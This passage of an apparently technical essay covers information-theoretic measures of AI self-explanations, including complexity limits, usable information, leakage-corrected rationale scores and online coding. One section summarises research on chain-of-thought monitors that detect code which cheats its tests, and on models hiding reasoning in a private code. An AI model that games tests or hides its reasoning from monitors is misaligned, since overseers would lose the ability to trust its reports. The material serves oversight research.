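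More generally, C(Y | X) can't exceed the length of Y by more than a constant, since a program can contain Y and print it. So the theorem never requires an explanation of one output to be much longer than the output. The limit is strongest when the output is incompressible and the model predicts it with certainty. Suppose a model has memorised a password of 1,000 random bits and always reproduces it correctly. Its log loss is zero and the password's complexity is about 1,000 bits. The logarithmic term accounts for 20 bits, so the explanation needs about 980. That is 140 characters at seven bits each, about as long as the password. This calculation ignores the theorem's constant, which could easily be larger than 1,000 bits, and then the theorem would set no limit.

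Ordinary text gives a weaker limit. Suppose the right output is a refusal letter of 600 characters, or about 150 tokens. At the 3.69 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues reported for stories, the model's log loss on the letter is 554 bits. The explanation needs to supply only the difference between the letter's complexity and those 554 bits. Nobody can calculate that complexity, but at seven bits per character it is at most 4,200 bits plus a constant. So the theorem requires at most about 520 characters of explanation, and probably far fewer, because English is very compressible.

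Suzuki and Wang consider whether the log loss could account for the whole right-hand side, so that the theorem would require nothing of the explanation. They show that this happens if Kolmogorov complexity is replaced by entropy, because a model's average log loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the outputs. It doesn't happen in their example of a single fixed output that, much like the password, is certain to occur and so has zero entropy, but has no short program. The theorem therefore constrains the explanation when outputs are complicated but predictable, as memorised facts are.

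A large language model knows a great many arbitrary facts, and the argument becomes much stronger when applied to all of them at once. Suppose a model knows a million unrelated ten-digit telephone numbers. Each takes 33.2 bits, so the whole list has a complexity of about 33 million bits. By the same reasoning as in the proof, any text that completely accounts for the model's answers must be about that long. Reading it would take about 72 hours without a break at 238 words a minute, the speed that Suzuki and Wang use. They also calculate that the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model, stored at four bits each, come to 28 billion bits. These parameters are also a complete explanation, and would take about seven years to read.

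### Must complete faithfulness be given up?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that, in most applications, people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They add that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. They are very probably right about explanations of an entire large language model. The telephone numbers alone would make a complete explanation unreadable, and almost no reader would want them included.

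But for Suzuki and Wang a faithful explanation matches a model's outputs, while for Jacovi and Goldberg it matches the process that produces them. "It refuses" is complete in Suzuki and Wang's sense but gives no information about the process, while "it refused because of the late payments" may be true of the process but leave out nearly everything else the model would do. (Suzuki and Wang note that the numbers inside the model can be counted as part of its output, in which case the theorem also covers explanations of those numbers.) So the theorem doesn't excuse a bank whose model gives a false reason for refusing a loan, because an explanation can be true even if it is too short to include everything.

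The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations, which excludes any explanation that gets even one probability slightly wrong. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to future work, though those limits would matter more in practice. In the loan example, 400 bits removed almost half the uncertainty about each decision.

The premise is also somewhat doubtful. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that probably nobody will be able to calculate how complex a real environment is in their sense. They think it is very complex because programs did not generate good text until large language models arrived. This is reasonable evidence that short programs for the task are hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exist.

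### How short can a sufficient explanation be?

Even if a complete explanation is out of reach, an explanation can be long enough for a particular purpose. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, tested how far models could shorten their self-explanations before these stopped supporting the right answer. The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing a summary Z of an input X that keeps what matters for a target Y. It maximizes

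I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

where β sets the penalty for each bit that the summary retains about the input. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak could not calculate either term for the models they used. They substituted the probability that a small language model gave to the correct answer after reading the explanation, which they call sufficiency, and the number of words that the explanation saved.

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak gave seven inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1, 2,590 school science questions with four options each. (The questions come from ARC-Challenge, a dataset unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) Each model chose an answer, explained it, and then rewrote the explanation nine times, with limits that cut its length by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read the question, the options and one version of the explanation. To limit leakage, they masked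 option letters and any option text copied word for word in an explanation. They ran everything in English and again in a Persian translation.

In English, the small model's accuracy was 71% without explanations and between 85% and 91% with full-length ones, depending on which model had written them. Both accuracy and sufficiency fell as the explanations got shorter, and they fell faster in Persian. Shortening English explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini by 90% lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points, leaving it above 84%. With explanations from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, the same cut lowered accuracy from about 90% to below 75%, most of the way back to the 71% without explanations. A shorter version could also lose sufficiency while staying very close to the original in meaning, as measured by a separate model that compares texts.

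The sufficiency figures without explanations are hard to believe. In Persian, the small model reportedly chose the right option 47.85% of the time but gave the right option an average probability of 72.82%. An option that isn't the model's first choice can have a probability of at most one half, so the average could reach only 73.9% even if the model were completely certain every time it was right and evenly split between two options every time it was wrong. Perhaps the baseline figure is the probability of whichever option the model chose. Taken at face value, the baseline would mean that the full explanations from two of the seven models made the right answer less probable in Persian, although accuracy rose for all seven. Accuracy is therefore the safer guide to how much the explanations helped.

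Neither measure shows whether the explanations help anyone predict a model's behaviour. The small model is scored on the correct answer, which may not be the answer the explained model gave, so an honest explanation of a wrong answer would score badly. The small model is also tested on the same question that the explanation was about. "Metal conducts heat better than wood" may be enough to tell a reader which of two spoons will get hot in a pan of soup, but it doesn't show how the model would answer if one were glass. In the bank example, the equivalent test would show the auditor an explanation of a refusal and ask whether the application should have been refused.

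## What can a limited reader learn beyond the answer itself?

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak scored explanations by their effect on one small language model. Mutual information doesn't account for the limits of such a reader, because it measures what someone could learn from a text if they could work out everything that follows from it. It is therefore a poor measure of how useful an explanation is to an auditor.

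### An encrypted explanation

Suppose the bank encrypts its forty-word explanations with a simple form of RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a text but only the key's owner decrypt it. The auditor receives a long number that doesn't improve their predictions. Yet the number has exactly as much mutual information with the model's decisions as the English text had, because each explanation has its own encrypted form. A reader with unlimited time could recover the text by encrypting every possible explanation until one matched. With a vocabulary of 1,024 words, there are about 10¹²⁰ forty-word texts to try.

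In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use RSA to argue that information theory should account for the limits on a reader's computing power. Cryptographers had already begun to study opponents with limited computing power, because Shannon had observed that almost no cipher is safe from an opponent with unlimited power.

The problem also arises without secret messages. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that replacing every sentence with its own arbitrary number leaves the mutual information unchanged. An explanation that read "48,113,207" would therefore score as well on mutual information as the sentence it replaced.

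### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the best possible predictor with the best predictor in a stated class V. The class might contain every scorecard that adds up points for each fact in an application, or every setting of the parameters in one neural network. A predictor f reads a message X and gives a probability f[X](Y) to the outcome Y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any f in V

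H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) for any f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ is an empty message. The last line defines usable information, or V-information: the reduction in log loss that the message makes possible for predictors in the class. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only straight-line predictions with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, the result is, apart from scale, R², the share of variance explained in an ordinary regression. The arrow matters, because usable information can differ in the two directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and recovering them from the product is not.

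The class of predictors must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the class gives certain probabilities after reading a message, the class must also contain a predictor that gives those probabilities regardless of the message. Usable information therefore can't be negative, because a predictor that ignores the message is always available. A neural network usually meets the condition if training can adjust all its parameters. A language model that only receives an explanation in its prompt may not, because it may be unable to disregard a misleading one. A real test can therefore produce a negative gain.

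An auditor already knows a good deal before reading the explanation, so the quantity we want is conditional. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to cover this:

I_V(E → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, E)

In the loan test, C consists of the original application, the refusal and the changed application. The saving of 0.412 bits per follow-up in the earlier example equals this quantity, provided nobody in the predictor's class could have predicted better in either round.

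The predictor needs to keep C when given the explanation. Suppose an explanation covers only the cases in which the application would mislead an experienced loan officer. A predictor with only the explanation would do worse than one with only the application, so comparing the two directly would give the explanation a negative score. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they measured how much the internal layers of ELMo, an older language model, reveal about parts of speech. In a direct comparison, the second layer had 0.04 bits less than the first. When the predictor also had the word itself each time, the difference was 0.02 bits, because the word already supplied part of the information that the second layer appeared to have lost.

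Usable information is an average over many cases. For a single case, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define pointwise V-information as

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the best predictor in the class without the message and g′ is the best with it. This can be negative, as it is when an explanation makes the predictor 95% sure of an approval and the model refuses. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated such scores for sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Cynthia chewed", which the data counted as ungrammatical, scored −3.51 bits. A model that had read the sentence gave that verdict about an eleventh of the probability it got from a model that hadn't. Some of the lowest scores turned out to be mistakes in the data, so a very negative score for an explanation may deserve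 a second look before anyone blames the explanation.

The pointwise score also depends on the population the case came from. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the review "That was great!", which could have a different number of bits among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. Likewise, the same explanation of a refused loan could score differently at two banks with different applicants, even with the same class of predictors.

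### When calculation adds information

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, which states that no calculation on a message can increase what the message reveals about something else:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t

The data processing inequality, under which processing X cannot increase the information it carries about Y, doesn't hold for usable information. Suppose X is a bank's encrypted messages, t decrypts them, and V contains ordinary readers of English. Then I_V(t(X) → Y) is large while I_V(X → Y) is about zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a transformation like t creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

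The same effect can occur without encryption. Suppose the model approves an application exactly when the applicant has either a guarantor or an account with the bank, but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. The application determines the decision, so its mutual information with the decision is one bit. But a scorecard that adds points for a guarantor and points for an account can't represent this rule. The best such scorecard predicts a 50% chance of approval every time, so the usable information is zero. If the application also had a line reading "exactly one of the two" or "both or neither", the scorecard could predict every decision. The line would add no mutual information, because it can be worked out from the rest of the application.

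A predictor with a four-row table, one row for each combination, already gets the full bit from the application, so the extra line adds nothing for it. A more capable class of predictors can therefore get less usable information from an explanation, because it can already extract more without it. Its log loss is never higher than a weaker class's, but the difference between its losses with and without the explanation can be larger or smaller. If a model always does the opposite of what its explanations imply, only predictors that can learn to reverse them benefit from them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", and a score in bits means little unless the predictor class is reported with it.

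This also answers an objection to explanations in general. Apart from any randomness, a model's parameters and input determine its decision, so an ideal predictor with a copy of the parameters would learn nothing from any explanation. People who own a model have the parameters too, but they still can't predict its decisions because they have no practical way of doing the calculation. An explanation may save them that calculation.

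### What a reasoning trace can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove several results about explanations that a model writes before its answer. In their notation, X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning trace, O is the model's output, and Y is some property of the output that a reader wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The reader sees the prompt and the trace but not the output. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible reader who has both, minus the accuracy of the best possible reader who has only the prompt. Then

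0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

The proof has three steps. First, for a given prompt and trace, the best guess is right with probability max p(y | x, z) with the trace and max p(y | x) without it, and these can't differ by more than the total amount by which the trace shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that total to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the old probabilities when the new ones are correct. Third, the average divergence over all prompts and traces is the conditional mutual information. Because the square root curve bends downwards, averaging before taking the root never lowers the limit, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the conditional mutual information.

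The published limit is looser than it needs to be. When one answer gains probability, the others lose the same amount, so the total shift counts every change twice. Half the total is enough for the first step, which lowers the limit to √(I/2). The difference is considerable when the prompt gives no clue about a yes/no property. Anwar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to show that a reader here needs at least 0.119 bits to reach 70% accuracy, an uplift of 20 points. With 0.119 bits, the published limit allows an uplift of 41 points, while the lower limit allows 20.3. Above 0.18 bits, the published limit rules out nothing because it exceeds 50 points, the largest uplift possible.

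Fano's inequality also implies that 90% accuracy requires at least 0.531 bits of information and 99% requires at least 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% raises the minimum by more than three times as much as going from 50% to 70%.

It follows from the theorem that a trace with no information about Y, beyond what the prompt provides, can't help an ideal reader. Anwar and colleagues also prove that information about the output in general isn't enough. The information splits exactly:

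I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

All of the information may be in the last term. A trace could reveal which variable names a program will use but nothing about whether the program cheats. Even information about Y may not improve the reader's accuracy. Suppose a reader thinks a program is 70% likely to be honest, and the trace changes that estimate to 60% in half of cases and 80% in the other half. The trace carries 0.035 bits about honesty, but the reader still guesses "honest" every time and is still right 70% of the time.

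The proof of the limit uses only the joint probabilities of the three variables, so the limit also holds for explanations written after the answer, with the answer to a follow-up input as Y. But it applies only to ideal readers, and a limited reader can gain more than it allows. A line that added no mutual information raised the scorecard's accuracy from 50% to 100%. Measured accuracy gains from real predictors, including NSG, are therefore not subject to this limit.

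For a practical reader, Anwar and colleagues derive a different inequality. They treat the reader as working in two stages: guess the output from the trace, with probabilities q(O | X, Z), and then judge whether such an output has the property, with probabilities v(Y | X, O). If π and g are the correct probabilities for these two stages, the reader's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

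ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))]

They call the first term the information gap and the second the elicitation error. An auditor who can't follow the trace has an information gap, while one who follows it perfectly but doesn't recognise cheating code as cheating has an elicitation error.

The sum is an upper limit on ε, and the true value may be much smaller. For example, a reader who correctly expects a trick but guesses the wrong one has a large information gap, yet may still catch every cheat. If a model hides its reasoning in a private code, the information gap could be enormous for every reader except that model. Using the model as its own reader removes the gap by definition, but the elicitation error remains. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present because they think current models have little ability to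 reason in a private code.

The property depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal reader who has both learns nothing more about it from the trace. A limited reader may learn more from the trace than from the output, so that I_V(Z → Y | X) exceeds I_V(O → Y | X), because "I'll just return the expected values" is easier to understand than two hundred lines of code that do so.

Anwar and colleagues note that a trace can meet their necessary condition merely by containing excerpts of the output. An explanation can also score well this way under the definitions of mutual and usable information.

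### Explanations that give the answer away

The problem is most severe when the predictor has to guess the answer that the explanation was written for. Much of the earlier work used this setup with rationales, which are short texts that justify a label, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question. A rationale that says "The answer is True" is an example of leakage, because it removes all uncertainty about a true/false label but the predictor learns nothing else from it.

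Hase and colleagues dealt with it by sorting. Their predictor makes three guesses at the model's output ŷ: from the input x and the explanation e, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the last guess is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. Write 1[ŷ | x, e] for 1 if the guess from x and e is right and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for the other guesses. Then

LAS₁ = average of 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x] over leaking explanations

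LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the accuracy gains from leaking and non-leaking explanations, giving the two groups equal weight. Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak and lead to 17 extra correct guesses, a gain of 0.20, while the other 15 lead to none. The plain gain in accuracy is 0.17, and LAS is 0.10.

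LAS reduces the weight of leaking explanations but doesn't remove their gains. Hase and colleagues intended this, since they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leak about 85% of the time in a dataset of common-sense questions (CoS-E) and 97% in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). At 97%, three explanations in every hundred determine half the score. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because LAS₀, the average for non-leaking explanations, has no explanations to include. The sorting is also rough, because on a yes/no question a predictor who flips a coin will, on average, mark half of all explanations as leaking.

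### Subtracting an empty explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to subtract the leak. For each question and answer, they construct an empty rationale b that joins the two in a statement. One of their questions is "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", and the answer is "refrigerator". The empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It contains the answer but no reason for it. Chen and colleagues then train two models to produce the answer y, one from b alone (g′) and one from b together with the actual rationale r (g):

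REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

This is pointwise conditional usable information given the empty rationale. A rationale that only repeats that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator should score about zero, while one that explains how cold slows decay should score higher if it makes the answer easier to produce.

Because b already contains the answer, there would be no uncertainty left for a rationale to remove if g′ could always pick the answer out. REV works on the mushroom question only because g′ receives the statement without the question, which leaves it uncertain whether to produce "refrigerator" or "mushrooms". REV must therefore partly reward rationales for helping g′ find the answer within a sentence.

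Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options each. Empty rationales scored low on REV, as its construction guarantees, but quite high on LAS and on RQ, a similar measure that predicts the correct label and doesn't correct for leakage. Crowdworkers judged rationales from four sources on 230 of the questions, and REV ranked the sources in the same order as the crowdworkers did, while LAS and RQ reversed the last two. REV also gave sentences that mention the answer but ignore the question an average of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human rationales, and it gave "Bark is covering" a score of −4.37 for a question about how dogs communicate.

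On e-SNLI, however, even human rationales averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rationales, most of which follow a template such as "A implies B". The baseline probably contributes at least as much, because e-SNLI has only three labels and an empty rationale such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" nearly gives away which one applies.

REV does not detect wrong answers and was not designed to. Of two large language models tested on a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, yet LaMDA's rationales scored slightly higher on average (0.99, against 0.92 for GPT-3's). Both models wrote rationales that supported whatever answer they had given.

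### Rewriting the words that leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, make the objection about the baseline in general terms and propose to remove the leak from the rationale instead. If R_L is the leaking part of a rationale R, they want to measure

I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

The two parts are usually tangled together in the same sentence, so RORA approximates this in three stages. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most count as leaks. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible label in turn, so that the same rationale appears with "The answer is True" and with "The answer is False". Finally, a predictor Φ trains on all the versions, with a penalty if the best way of using the rationale differs from one version to another. This pushes it to ignore the words that changed. The score is the average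 of

log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x, ∅)

where Θ is a predictor trained without rationales. Simply blanking out the leaking words would not work as well. A blank in front of a verb, for example, is often a missing "not", and a model can learn to exploit that.

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Its human rationales are lists of relevant facts (people can ride horses, and Chuck Norris is a person). A good score should be about the same for these facts with or without the answer added after them, and much lower for the answer alone.

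| Score | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable information, uncorrected | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The rows use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Uncorrected usable information gives the bare answer more than five times the score of the facts. The bare answer's score of 0.673 is close to the maximum for a true/false answer, which is 0.693, or one bit expressed in natural logarithms. LAS ranks the empty restatement above the facts, as does REV by a small margin. Only RORA ranks the four as intended.

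On ECQA, REV did much better, with scores of 0.013 for empty rationales and 0.284 for human ones. LAS again scored the empty ones higher, at 0.425 against 0.365. On RORA, empty rationales scored 0.325 and human ones 1.30, so even after RORA's correction the empty ones received about a quarter of the human score. Jiang and colleagues also found that restating the question scored 0.436 on REV, because REV's predictor is never given the question itself.

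RORA's scores correlated better than REV's with human ratings of individual rationales on StrategyQA, though the correlation was still modest (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). The result also depends on manually chosen settings, such as how strongly a word must predict the label before it counts as a leak, although the ranking held over a fairly wide range of settings.

Treating whatever a simple model can use as a leak has a deeper problem, because no formula can distinguish a disguised answer from a very clear reason if both consist of the same words. In the bank's case, "late" probably appears in far more explanations of refusals than of approvals. A small model would learn this, RORA would flag the word, and the rewriting stage might replace it with "on time". The predictor would then learn to ignore the reason the bank wanted to know. Jiang and colleagues rightly argue that a simple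 explanation isn't always a good one. But usable information was meant to reward an explanation for making things easy to work out, and RORA withdraws some of that reward when the explanation makes them too easy.

LAS uses the explained model's answer as the prediction target, while RORA and RQ use the dataset label. REV's two models also learn from such labels, even when they later score a rationale for a different answer. RORA, RQ and REV are therefore better suited to testing whether a text justifies a label than whether it helps anyone predict a model's answers.

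### Asking about a different input

Testing with follow-up inputs avoids most of this problem. The explanation "I refused the loan" adds nothing, because C already includes the refusal. An explanation that only repeats part of C carries zero conditional usable information for any class of predictors that can read C.

Unless the predictor has the original answer in both rounds, an explanation can earn credit just by repeating it. Suppose a test leaves the answer out of the round without the explanation, the model approves and refuses applications equally often, and 80% of changed applications get the same decision as the original. An explanation that only repeats the refusal then saves 0.28 bits per follow-up.

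Using several follow-ups for each explanation also helps. The explanation stays the same while the application changes, so if the model approves ten variants and refuses ten, a hint of "approve" or "refuse" can't be right for all of them. The predictor has to combine the explanation with what changed to tell the variants apart. But if nineteen of the twenty get the same decision, a hint is nearly enough. If those nineteen are refusals, for example, the predictor could get nearly all of them right from "This applicant was nowhere near approval", which gives no reason for the decision.

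Some leakage remains even in a balanced set. An explanation may state the answer to a follow-up outright, as in "I would have approved this without the late payments", and a model given the follow-ups in advance could list all the answers. An explanation can also reveal the name of a category that the test was supposed to hide. It can also give the predictor information about the subject matter instead of the model. If an explanation mentions that a default stays on a credit record for years, a predictor that lacked this information may make better guesses about any competent lender.

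A tester can prevent the most obvious leaks by writing the follow-ups after the explanation is final and leaving out any case it mentions. But an honest and useful explanation might include "I would have approved this without the late payments", and a test that always excluded that case would give no credit for the statement. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* instead counts only follow-ups to which the explanation implies an answer. A reasonable compromise is to include the case along with others that the explanation covers only by implication, such as one late payment instead of two, or two late payments from five years ago.

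## How can these quantities be estimated from limited data?

Mutual information and usable information are averages over infinitely many cases. Mutual information assumes the best possible predictor, and usable information assumes the best one in a stated class. A bank scoring its model's explanations might have only a thousand follow-ups and whatever predictor it managed to train. Statisticians have a coding method that needs only these. Unlike the break-even points for the two-part code, this method also allows for an auditor who learns from the decisions while reading them.

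### Coding the answers while learning to predict them

The method is online coding, also known as prequential coding. The bank and the auditor both have the applications. They start with identical copies of a predictor and agree on exactly how to train it, including the random numbers. The predictor gives probabilities for the first decision, and the bank sends that decision in a code based on them. The auditor decodes it, and both sides train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, so the bank can use the improved predictor to send the second decision, and so on to the end. The total length is

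L = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p_{N−1}(y_N | x_N)

where pₙ is the predictor after training on the first n decisions. Each term is the log loss on a decision that the predictor has not yet seen. A graph of these losses against the number of decisions seen so far is the predictor's learning curve, and L is the area under it.

The bank never sends the predictor's parameters, because the auditor gets them by training its own copy. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits this saves when sending the labels for 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Sending the labels took 199,000 bits when all ten digits were treated as equally likely. Sending the parameters of a good network at 32 bits each would take more than 8.6 million bits. Online coding took 4,100 bits, and the final network was 99.5% accurate on new images.

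Retraining after every label is expensive. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the total work grows with the square of the number of labels. Blier and Ollivier therefore retrain only at chosen points t₁, t₂, …, t_S = N and send a whole block of labels between one point and the next:

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Σₙ −log₂ pₛ(yₙ | xₙ)

Here K is the number of possible answers. The first block uses equal probabilities because no predictor has been trained yet. In the double sum, s runs from 1 to S − 1, n runs over the block from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁, and pₛ is the predictor trained on the first tₛ labels. The result is usually a little longer than the exact version because the predictor is not retrained within a block.

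To score explanations, the bank does this twice, once with the explanations as part of the predictor's input and once without. Suppose it gets these losses:

| Decisions | Loss without explanations (bits each) | Loss with explanations (bits each) | Saving in the block (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 65–128 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 19.2 |
| 129–256 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| 257–512 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 25.6 |
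| 513–1,024 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 15.4 |

The explanations save 86 bits in total. Someone who tested only the last pair of predictors would have found a saving of 0.03 bits per decision and might have concluded that the explanations were nearly worthless.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, split an online code length into two parts. One is the loss that the fully trained predictor would still have on the same number of new cases. The rest, which they call excess description length, measures what the predictor learned during training. If the last losses in the table also hold for new decisions, the total without explanations is 612 bits, of which 512 are leftover loss and 100 are learning. With explanations, it is 527 bits, of which 481 are leftover loss and 45 are learning. So about 55 of the 86 bits come from things the predictor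 no longer had to learn from the decisions, and only 31 from uncertainty that a thousand decisions could not remove. (*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the same area between the curve and the final loss to estimate how many bits a trained model contains, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls the estimate crude.)

Accuracy can fail to reveal this difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained small networks to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations and, as a control, to predict arbitrary labels. Using the lowest layer, the networks were 93.7% accurate on parts of speech and 96.3% on the arbitrary labels. But the arbitrary labels took far more examples to learn, so their online code was 302,000 bits long, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech.

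An online code length depends on the training method as well as the data. Donoway and colleagues point out that it also changes with the order of the examples, so a fair comparison uses the same order in both rounds or averages over several orders. Large networks can also predict badly at first. On a set of small photographs, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000. With a few hundred follow-ups, a large predictor might never make up for its early losses, and its high total would then be little evidence about the explanations.

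### Rissanen Data Analysis

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) made the closest early use of online coding on explanations in *Rissanen Data Analysis*. To find out which kinds of help make a dataset's labels easier to predict, they added each kind to the input and checked whether it shortened the online code for the labels.

One of their tests used 10,000 examples from e-SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. For each example, people had marked the words that mattered and written an explanation of the right label. In one example, the first sentence is "A man and a woman are dancing in the crowd" and the second is "A man and woman dance alone". The written explanation is "Being in a crowd means not alone."

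Perez and colleagues divided the examples into nine blocks. The first block ended at 64 examples, and each later block ended at a fixed multiple of the previous cut-off. To depend less on any one learner, they trained ten models, ranging from a simple word-counting classifier to large pretrained networks, and coded each block with whichever did best. Specifying the chosen model takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per block, or 27 bits in all, which is negligible compared with the 15,850 bits needed to encode 10,000 three-way labels by giving each option equal probability. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

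Both kinds of help shortened the code greatly, and the marked words shortened it more than the written explanations did. Showing only the marked words and hiding the rest worked almost as well as marking them in the full text. Perez and colleagues conclude that written explanations are useful but harder for a model to exploit. A model has to learn how such explanations reveal the label, and the examples it needs to learn this add to the length of an online code. The result is still a little surprising, since by Hase and colleagues' estimate 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label. The marks may leak it as well, because the people who chose the words knew the answer. Perez and colleagues checked part of this by showing the pattern of marks with every word hidden, and the code was much longer than with the words visible.

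People wrote these explanations to explain why a label was correct, not why a model gave an answer, so the result is not evidence about self-explanations. The method would apply to self-explanations if the explained model's answers to follow-up inputs replaced the labels, but it takes considerable computation. Using eight retraining points, ten kinds of model and five seeds means training 400 predictors for each version of the input, not counting the runs used to choose their settings.

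Another of their experiments bears on how much training a predictor should have. On questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, they marked the paragraphs that answered simpler sub-questions. The marks helped a pretrained model only a little at first, more as it began to learn the task, and less again as it learned to answer without them. Earlier studies had tested only fully trained models, and some had concluded that breaking questions down hardly helped. An explanation could look useless for the same reason if the predictor had already been trained on thousands of the explained model's answers.

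### How much information can a sample prove?

Online coding measures what particular learners gained. Estimating mutual information itself is much harder when the variables are long texts. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and returns a figure that the true mutual information exceeds at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a method will with probability at least 96% return no more than

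2 ln N + 5 nats

With 1,000 samples the limit is 27 bits, and with a million it is 47.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 explanations and all of them are different. The tester can't tell whether they come from an astronomical number of possible texts or from 148 million equally likely ones, because 1,000 draws from the smaller set would contain a repeat only about once in 300 attempts. In the second case the explanations have an entropy of only 27 bits, so they can't carry more than 27 bits of information about anything. A method that is reliable for every distribution has to allow for this case, even when the true value is hundreds of bits.

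A popular family of estimators has an even lower ceiling. A contrastive estimate measures how well a text can be matched with its partner among K candidates. Anwar and colleagues use a form of it to reward models for reasoning traces that are informative about their outputs. They sample 16 traces z₁, …, z₁₆ for a prompt x and calculate, for an output o that followed trace z,

Î = log₂ π(o | x, z) − log₂ [(1/16) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ)]

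where π is the model's own probability. The trace z is one of the sixteen. Even if the other fifteen make the output impossible, the average in the brackets is still a sixteenth of π(o | x, z), so Î can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. (Anwar and colleagues then divide by the output's length, so that the reward doesn't favour long outputs.) Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that estimates of this kind are, on average, never above the true value. They also showed that the alternatives without this cap tend to vary wildly when there is a lot of information to measure.

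McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on artificial data with a known mutual information of 106.3 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. The contrastive estimate was 4.85 nats, which is ln 128. Other lower bounds gave between 10 and 62 nats, even though the researchers tuned each one knowing the true value. The only accurate estimate, 104.2 nats, came from training one model to predict a variable without seeing its partner and another to predict it from its partner, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's.

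This difference in log loss can be higher or lower than the true value, because each fitted model's loss is at least as high as the ideal model's and the two excesses may not cancel. McAllester and Stratos used this method to estimate 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value was presumably about zero, they got −2.4 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, but the error is reassuringly small. A method that works for every distribution would need around 10¹⁷ pairs to certify 120 bits.

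### Why yes/no answers are easier

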